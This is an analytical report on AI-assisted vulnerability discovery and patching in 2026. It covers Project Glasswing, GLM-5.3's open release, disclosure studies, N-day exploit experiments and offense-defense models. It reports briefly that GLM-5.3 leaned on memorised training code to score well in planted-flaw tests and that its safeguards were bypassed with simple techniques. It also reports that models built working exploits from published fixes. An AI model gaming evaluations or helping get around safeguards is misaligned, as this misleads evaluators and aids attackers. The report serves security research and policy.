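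The participants got a much better tool than anyone else had. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed AISI's whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how many of a set of attack goals a model achieves. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the best models available to Chinese companies, scored 21.4.

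The first partners had the model for almost five months before anyone could download the GLM-5.3 weights, and the organizations that joined on 2 June had about 87 days. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Even if a June participant reported a flaw in another organization's software on its first day, the 90 days had not passed when the weights came out.

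### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company argued advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies.

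Three outside groups then measured its capabilities. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had found a similar lag for the previous version. Z.ai therefore kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, and its August model roughly matched the leading models from April.

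The gap between the two models was smallest in Anthropic's own test. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test of 13 simulated attacks, each of which required it to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building individual attacks, while the newest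 closed models were far better at carrying out whole operations.

Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the scores. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model used code recalled from its training data in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Recalling the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but helps much less with a flaw that was always there. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so this may inflate scores for both open and closed models.

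GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but Irregular's tests support it, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks.

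### From a finding to a fix

Finding a flaw protects people only if somebody then checks that it is real, reports it to the software's maintainers, and writes and releases a patch. On 22 May Anthropic published counts for each of these stages. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table shows how many of those 6,202 reached each stage.

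| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible high- or critical-severity flaws | 6,202 |
| Flaws that security experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the experts also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

When the model reported a flaw, the flaw was real about nine times in ten, but the model often overrated how serious it was. More flaws were held up later, in checking and patching. After several weeks of work, experts had checked little more than a quarter of the flaws, and maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 reported to them. Anthropic had sent 175 of those 530 unchecked, because some maintainers had asked for reports directly.

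Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day periods had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Several maintainers told the company they lacked the capacity to handle the reports, and some asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

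The partners had more encouraging results when they searched their own software. Together they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Most of these figures are hard to check because Anthropic could give few details without exposing users to unfixed flaws.

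Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase. Mozilla's speed suggests that open-source projects like Firefox can handle a large number of findings when they have staff to work on them.

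### What VulnCheck counted in November

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and the attacks that use them, examined the ledger after its 2 November update. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total had grown to 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them, fewer than six in a thousand, as fixed.

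The ratio understates how well maintainers responded. The total seems to include everything the model has flagged, whatever its severity, and experts had checked only a small part of the findings in May. Patrick Garrity, VulnCheck's analyst, counted 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public, and the ledger's 217 fixes are about 3% of those. Some fixes also appear to be missing from the ledger. Garrity used other records to trace 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so the real number of fixes is probably at least twice the ledger's.

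Even with that correction, the backlog grew quickly. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. The number marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw first. Users benefit equally whoever fixes a flaw, but the overlap is worrying because an attacker who searches the same code with a similar model might also find the flaws that remain unfixed.

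Checking reports also caused problems. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can choose to join, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Results like these give volunteers good reason to stop reading the reports. Anthropic's ledger gave a true positive rate of 94.2%, but that rate covers findings across many projects and isn't directly comparable with the results from a handful of reports about one program.

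### How Mosk measured the effect

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London studied the partners using a record that does not depend on Anthropic. A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE identifier and an entry in an international catalog, which names the affected product and the date of publication. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. Other catalogs list the flaws that attackers have used, and vendors' acknowledgments often name whoever found a flaw.

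The treated group is the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, that make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and could not join Glasswing at any point. Most other companies make a poor comparison after 2 June because some of them may be among the 150 unnamed organizations.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the partners' disclosures changed with how much the Chinese firms' disclosures changed over the same months. Anything that affected both groups in equal proportion drops out. For firm *i* in month *t*, Mosk estimated

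log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β*·*D*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ,

where *N* is the number of flaws that the firm disclosed. The term *α* captures lasting differences between firms, *δ* captures whatever changed for all of them in a given month, and *ε* is the remaining noise. *D* equals one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so *β* is the effect of access. The logarithm makes this a comparison of growth rates, which is necessary because an average Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch and most Chinese firms disclosed fewer than one.

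Using data from the six months before and the six months after the launch, Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784, which means the partners' disclosures grew by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784) relative to the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 extra flaws a month for each partner, or roughly 470 for all 13.

Several checks support the estimate. The two groups had moved in parallel before the partners got the model, and repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect. With only 13 treated firms, one unusual firm could distort the average, but the increase was still large when any one of them was left out. In a statistical test designed for small numbers of treated firms, the probability of so large an effect arising by chance was 0.2%.

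The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Mosk compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was about 40% and only marginally significant by the usual test. That comparison had to stop in May, and the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months of access. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger public models from April onward, which Chinese firms could not use either, so some of the doubling may come from those models. An effect of Mythos Preview remained after Mosk accounted for the Glasswing firms' access to Anthropic's public models from February.

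### More flaws, fixed as quickly

Mosk found little sign that the rise in disclosures came from trivial flaws or from old ones that companies had withheld. The number of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose about two and a half times. The number of flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password doubled. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing old flaws would have lengthened it.

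Before gaining access to Mythos Preview, the average partner published about four flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterward it published 32 a month. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled and account for most of the total increase. They came mostly from people who had not previously been credited with finding a flaw. These people had no access to Mythos Preview but may have used public AI models.

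Vendors did not slow down under the extra work. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records the dates of each report and the vendor's fix. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms relative to other vendors. Organizations that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still passed on fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws within a day at the median.

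These measures miss any backlog of flaws known only to the company. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, most of them undisclosed. Publishing that many at 470 extra disclosures a month would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 came from about 50 organizations and the 470 from 13, and because companies fix some flaws without publishing them. Still, Mosk concludes that fixing flaws may become the bottleneck, as Anthropic had already reported for open-source software.

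### What attackers did

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, because each entry tells them where to look. Mosk checked how many of the disclosed flaws attackers later used. Before the launch, attackers had used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which are flaws attackers were already using on the day of publication, fell by about 70%.

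The share of flaws that attackers used fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws, not because attacks became rarer. Of the flaws these firms published each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. So the extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not found or did not want, and publishing them did no visible harm.

It is harder to say whether fixing these flaws did any good. If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not. Mosk offers the plausible explanation that attackers had developed most of the mid-2026 zero-days before the launch. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, too few to reveal even a substantial decline in half a year. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in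 either direction, and Mosk treats the fall in the share as suggestive.

The study's timing also limits the evidence. Mosk followed each flaw for three months and so could include only those published by June, which means most of the attacks in that test happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The study therefore covers the period when the partners had a better tool than the attackers, and it provides little evidence about what happens once both sides have such a tool. It also records when a vendor releases a fix, but a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to build an exploit.

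### Why the two counts disagree

Mosk's study describes a success and VulnCheck's count describes a failure, but they measure different work. Microsoft and Apple search their own code, and their engineers can confirm and repair a flaw without asking anyone. Anthropic searched other people's code, so each finding had to be checked and then wait for a maintainer, often a volunteer, who had not requested it.

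Garrity counted 442 flaws, about 63 a month, that he could attribute to Anthropic. When Google's staff use Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Google's software, the flaw's record may not mention Anthropic. VulnCheck's estimate that Glasswing accounts for about 0.5% of this year's published flaws therefore leaves out most of the program's likely effect. Mosk's count of 470 extra flaws a month includes these unattributed flaws, but it cannot show which of them Mythos Preview found.

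In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for companies to scan their own code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported from its Mythos Preview scans. The two numbers cover different severities, but Anthropic attributes the difference in speed mainly to companies fixing their own code. Mosk's results weakly suggest the same pattern. The estimated effect rises when the Linux Foundation is left out, which implies that its disclosures grew less than the average partner's.

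### Whom the head start helped

Project Glasswing worked as Anthropic intended for the large vendors. They found and fixed many more serious flaws than they would have otherwise, without slowing down, and did much of it before GLM-5.3 appeared. Because billions of people use their products, many who never heard of the program benefit from it. The size of that benefit is unknown because nobody knows how many of those flaws GLM-5.3's users would have found.

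The period after August has been quieter than the warnings suggested. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), an article on the hosting company Donweb's blog, reports that by 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. These findings are weak evidence of safety, because five or six weeks is a short time and victims can rarely tell which tool an intruder used. They are also weak evidence that Glasswing was the reason for the quiet, since criminals may need longer to change how they work.

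For open-source software, the head start mostly produced a list of findings, with too few people to deal with them. Anthropic had expected a shortage of findings, and its budget reflects that mistake. It offered 25 times as much in credits for using the model as in donations to open-source security groups. In May it partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. Paying maintainers, or sending them a tested patch with each report, would probably have protected more people than another 10,000 findings.

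Independent security researchers had no access either, although vendors credited about 7,200 of them and their teams with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' software. Mosk suggests that this shift spread some of the benefit to software that Mythos Preview had not reached. The increase is small, roughly one extra flaw every three years for a typical researcher in this group, and the decline in reports on the partners' code may partly continue an earlier trend. Independent researchers have been able to use GLM-5.3 since late August, which supports Z.ai's argument for publishing it.

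Chinese companies had to rely on weaker domestic models for the whole period. Anthropic's restriction may have made sense for national security, but it also affects people elsewhere. The flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which they hijack in large numbers and use as a network for further attacks.

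## How quickly software fixes reach the people who need them

When a Project Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, its customers stay exposed until the fixed version is running on their machines, and the fix shows attackers which code was faulty. Security engineers call a flaw an N-day when the software's maker has disclosed it, usually with a fix, but some machines still run the old version. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit Windows computers 59 days after Microsoft released the fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

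### The two delays in the patch gap

In an open-source project such as Firefox, a fix goes through four steps:

1. A developer adds the fix to the source code, which anyone can read.
2. Engineers test it and include it in a release.
3. Users' machines download the release.
4. Users restart the program, and the new version takes over.

The patch gap runs from the first step to the last. It consists of a release delay, which ends when the update comes out, and an installation delay, which ends when the user restarts. Attackers can start at step 1 by reading the changed code, unless the company keeps its source code secret. In that case they have to wait for the release and compare the old program files with the new ones, so the release delay gives them no head start.

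Suppose the release delay is *r* days, the installation delay is *i* days, and an attacker needs *e* days to turn the fix into a working attack. The user is then exposed for

max(0, *r* + *i* − *e*)

days. Attackers used to need a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. If a fix waits 19 days for a release, the user waits another week to restart, and the attacker needs 30 days, the user is never exposed. If the attacker needs only one day, the same user is exposed for 25 days, although nobody has become slower at patching.

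### Anthropic's experiment with Mythos Preview

Xiao and colleagues measured how much AI shortens the attacker's work. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code on web pages, and 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, the model saw the changed code and working copies of the old and new versions, but was told only the flaw's location and severity. For Windows, it had the old and new program files, an automatic comparison of them and Microsoft's short public notice. It had no internet access in either test. The model had to trigger the flaw and crash the software, then build an exploit that gave it unauthorized access.

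| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Normal speed of updates | Median of 19 days until release | 7 days to reach 90% of machines, 11 days until a forced restart |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. An attacker with the model could have had a working exploit for the first flaw 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. The update times for Windows come from Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organizations, which probably installs updates faster than most companies do on their own.

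Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and used one to gain full control of the machine. Companies that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be leaving the wrong machines exposed.

The experiment covers one stage of an attack. Criminals also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run code on the machine. Few people could use Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic's public model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards off.

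### Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3

By October anyone could run GLM-5.3, and Ament and colleagues tested whether it could build attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model some simple tools and the information that was public on release day. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that they told the model to look for such fixes and left it to choose the flaws and plan the attack. The model had to build a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything else.

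GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. A real attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation too. No company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

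These attacks would have worked on people who had installed every available update. Users can shorten the installation delay by updating promptly, but they can't shorten the release delay.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine a flaw that already had a published fix with a second, undisclosed flaw. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered the second flaw in every attempt. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which closed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect similar attacks to be harder now. Because the attacks needed both flaws, Mozilla could also have blocked them by shipping the published fix sooner.

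The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of compute. The researchers do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, whose weights were due out in early November. Early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. The researchers did not test whether open-weight models can work from closed-source updates, as Mythos Preview did with Windows, and they make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models overall.

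### Releasing updates faster

Browser makers have spent years shortening the delay between finishing a fix and releasing it. According to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023), Chrome's delay averaged 35 days until 2020, when releasing updates every two weeks cut it to around 15. Chrome moved to weekly updates in 2023. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced the same change for Firefox in May, because finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship. In September both browsers also began releasing a major new version every two weeks instead of every four.

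Firefox was already releasing weekly when GLM-5.3 broke the six versions. A fix that is ready at a random moment in the week waits 3.5 days on average for the next release, and testing adds to that. GLM-5.3 took no more than two days. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a trial of two security releases a week, which would cut the average wait to under two days. To be sure of beating a 12-hour attack, a company would have to release at least twice a day.

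Frequent releases also create work for other people. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) reports that support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a typical release. With a major version every two weeks, ten of every 14 days are busy, and Mozilla acknowledges that its support volunteers may burn out. Some companies want to test each version with their own software before they install it. Google keeps a slower release channel for them, but *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) advises companies to move most of their staff to the two-week channel.

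AI-assisted searching for flaws makes fast delivery of fixes more urgent, because each published fix may help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

### Keeping fixes private until they ship

Mozilla describes its security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaws, according to KIberblick. This disguise used to work, but Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* warns developers that AI tools can now work out the flaw behind most fixes and often how to trigger it. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws.

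A fix that becomes public only on the day of its release has no release delay, but open-source projects struggle to keep fixes secret until then. Linux developers often repair a flaw in public without drawing attention to it and tell only a closed list of engineers why the change matters. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes an outsider who noticed one such repair, worked out why it mattered, and announced it, breaking the embargo (the agreement to keep quiet).

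Even a hint about a flaw may be enough for attackers to find it. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains software written in the programming language OCaml. In August he saw attackers testing his web server for a flaw minutes after he had publicly proposed a fix. He then found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about (Madhavapeddy 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Projects would therefore have to hide a flaw's existence as well as its fix.

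Handling everything in private also takes more staff time. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with an embargo of up to 90 days, describes his processes as "bursting at the seams". In the same discussion, Obenour (2026) quotes the maintainer Willy Tarreau, who says he has largely given up on embargoes and instead releases fixes quickly, leaving unneeded details out of his descriptions.

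A large coalition can still keep software flaws secret for a while. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which maintainers and security companies repaired critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and prepared protections before disclosing the flaws. But few flaws will get two months of work from such a group.

Secrecy also raises a question of fairness. Saini objects in *AI Openness* that several companies now pool AI-discovered flaws privately and give the fixes first to paying subscribers or approved members. Organizations outside these schemes, such as small hospitals, get the fixes later.

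### Getting users to restart

Once an update is released, attackers can look for the flaw it fixes by comparing the new program with the old one, so delays in installing it matter even for closed-source software. Chrome has downloaded its updates in the background since 2008 but applies them only when it restarts. Google considers the wait for users to restart a significant source of risk.

Companies can set Chrome to remind employees to restart it and then force a restart after a set time. For home users, Google is looking for times when a restart won't disrupt anything. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac restarts automatically if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace parts of the browser one at a time while it runs, but has given no date for it.

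A forced restart suits a browser better than a machine that monitors patients or runs a production line. Forced updates also spread mistakes as quickly as repairs, so engineers usually send an update to a small share of users first, which delays the fix for everyone else.

### Rewriting old code

Faster patching does not reduce the number of flaws. Much of the older software, including most of Chrome, is written in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers have relied heavily on these memory errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of them because the compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects unsafe code unless the programmer explicitly permits it.

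In July 2026 the vast majority of Chrome's code was still C++. Google is moving to Rust first in the parts that have produced the most flaws, such as those that read images and fonts, and is building shared tools so that its engineers can use Rust routinely. It is also making the existing C++ safer, and 97% of Chrome's own C++ code now passes strict checks for one common kind of memory error. Google expects the gains from such repairs to shrink within a few years and sees Rust as the long-term answer. It hopes that AI will speed up projects that would once have taken years, but gives no completion date.

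AI-written code may bring new mistakes into software that has worked for years. The password company 1Password had two frontier models repair six serious flaws under many different conditions. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report that the models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's normal behavior. Their repairs often covered only some of the ways to reach a flaw. The test concerned repairs rather than complete rewrites, but a rewrite also has to preserve thousands of details that users depend on. Skilled engineers would have to check the rewrite, and maintainers already have too few of them.

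Even a perfect rewrite of Chrome in Rust would not prevent flaws such as path traversals, in which a program can reach files outside the folder meant for it. The flaw Madhavapeddy fixed was a path traversal, and it occurred even though OCaml is itself memory-safe.

### Old encryption keys

People can be slow to replace something unsafe even when the remedy is old and gives attackers no clue, as RSA keys show. RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into two prime factors. The more bits the number has, the harder it is to factor.

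The largest publicly factored RSA challenge number had 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips, and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

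Many systems still use 1024-bit keys, although experts have advised against them for more than a decade. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the usual method for numbers this large, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. Weis considers these keys vulnerable to many organizations that own large fleets of data-center chips. Most criminals lack such fleets, so small actors probably have to wait for the cost to fall further. Anyone still using such a key can switch to a longer one now, but switching will not protect encrypted messages that a spy has already copied.

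### Equipment that cannot be updated quickly

Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household gadgets are the hardest to patch, according to Xiao and colleagues. Some must run without interruption, some allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods, and some accept software only from a manufacturer that may be slow to provide it. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

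A factory that stops its machines for maintenance once a year would wait six months on average to install a fix that arrived at a random time. That is longer than the interval between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Releasing fixes weekly would not help this factory, and a forced restart could damage its products or endanger its workers.

Operators can protect such equipment without changing its software by disconnecting it from the internet or allowing only a few known computers to reach it. A network provider can also block known attacks before they arrive, which is called virtual patching. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists virtual patching among Madhavapeddy's proposals for open-source software. Virtual patching can start soon after someone identifies the attack, but it fails if the attacker finds a variation that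 the filter misses or is already inside the network.

Replacing the equipment can take years, because factories and hospitals buy expensive machines to last. For the next generation of machines, buyers could shorten the delay by requiring manufacturers to provide updates throughout a machine's working life and to make them installable without a long shutdown. Machines already in use will mostly have to be protected by network isolation and traffic filtering.

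## Whether better defending AI can offset cheaper attacking AI

The performance effect gives large companies much better AI than a criminal can afford, which gives many people hope. By the time a small actor can run a model able to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's security supplier should be guarding that network with a stronger one. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, parodies the short version of this argument heard on social media: "My good AI will take down your rogue AI."

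The argument that better defending AI can offset cheaper attacking AI depends on three conditions. Defenders must use the stronger AI, not just be able to buy it. More capable AI must be able to solve the problem, which it can't when defenders are waiting for a factory's yearly maintenance stop. Protection must also cover everything an attacker could attack, because a perfect defense of one server does nothing for the unprotected server beside it.

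### Why growth on both sides can help attackers first

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. Political scientists often treat it as a fixed ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, and it should then take $6 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, drop that assumption. They write the expected success of an attack as

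E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*),

where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's. For any chosen level of success *S*\*, they define

*R*(*D*) = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*).

A larger *R* means an easier attack. In the example above, *R* is one third. Growth favors offense if *R* rises as the defender spends more, and defense if *R* falls.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border hardly helps, because the attacker goes around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

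They expect undiscovered software flaws to follow a similar pattern. At low levels of investment, more searching mostly helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but at high levels defenders have already found nearly everything. A simplified calculation gives the same result. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side independently has a chance *p* of finding any given one. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

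| Chance *p* that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Attackers gain if AI raises *p* from 1% to 10% for everyone, while defenders gain by the same amount if it raises *p* from 90% to 99%. Nobody knows where most software falls on this scale, but the tens of thousands of findings from Project Glasswing suggest that much open-source code is still some way from the safe end.

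The calculation also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If overworked maintainers can fix only half of the flaws, however many their AI reports, then attackers who find all 20 can still exploit 10, and defenders never reach the stage where growth favors them. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not treat the pattern as universal. They think defense against drone swarms may follow it but missile defense probably does not.

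### How many flaws defenders must fix

A defender's lead can be put into the same terms. Suppose an attacker's AI finds *k* flaws in a system, and each has a chance *f* of being already fixed. The chance that the attacker can use none of them is *f*ᵏ. If the attack requires two usable flaws, it fails when at most one is left, which has probability

*f*ᵏ + *k*(1 − *f*)*f*ᵏ⁻¹.

| Flaws found, *k* | Chance each is fixed, *f* | Safe if one flaw is enough | Safe if the attack needs two |
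|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 90% | Under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 99.5% |

If defenders fix 90% of flaws, an attacker who has found ten will still have a usable one about two times in three. The attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on *k*(1 − *f*), the expected number of usable flaws, where *k* is the number the attacker has found and *f* is the fraction fixed. If better AI lets attackers find ten times as many flaws, defenders must cut the unfixed share to a tenth of its previous level to keep the risk the same.

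Automated repair fell far short of this standard in 2025. In a competition run by DARPA, AI found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). At *f* = 0.61, a system in which the attacker has found ten flaws has less than a 1% chance of being safe. Planted flaws may differ from the ones attackers find, and models have improved a lot since then.

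Requiring an attacker to combine two flaws helps defenders most when few flaws remain unfixed. If ten flaws are found and each has a 99% chance of being fixed, this requirement cuts the chance of a successful attack from 9.6% to 0.4%. The 0.4% figure assumes that any two remaining flaws can be combined, which favors the attacker. Browser makers use this approach when they isolate the part that runs web pages, so that breaking into it does not give access to the rest of the computer. GLM-5.3 needed two flaws to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, and it found both.

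Its other main assumption, that each flaw is fixed or unfixed independently of the rest, is less realistic. Suppose 90% of machines have every fix and 10% have none. The average *f* is still 0.9, but the chance that a randomly chosen machine is safe rises from 35% to 90%. The other 10% are open however many flaws the attack needs, and an attacker who can scan the internet will look for them. A second kind of dependence helps defenders. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first may have fixed more of the flaws attackers find than their overall fix rate suggests.

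The formula also leaves out intruders who log in with a stolen password and the chance that defenders detect an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers need only one critical flaw, but that most attacks take several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's simulation The Last Ones, an intruder would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Detection helps only if a person or program responds before the attack is over.

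### Who gets to use the stronger AI

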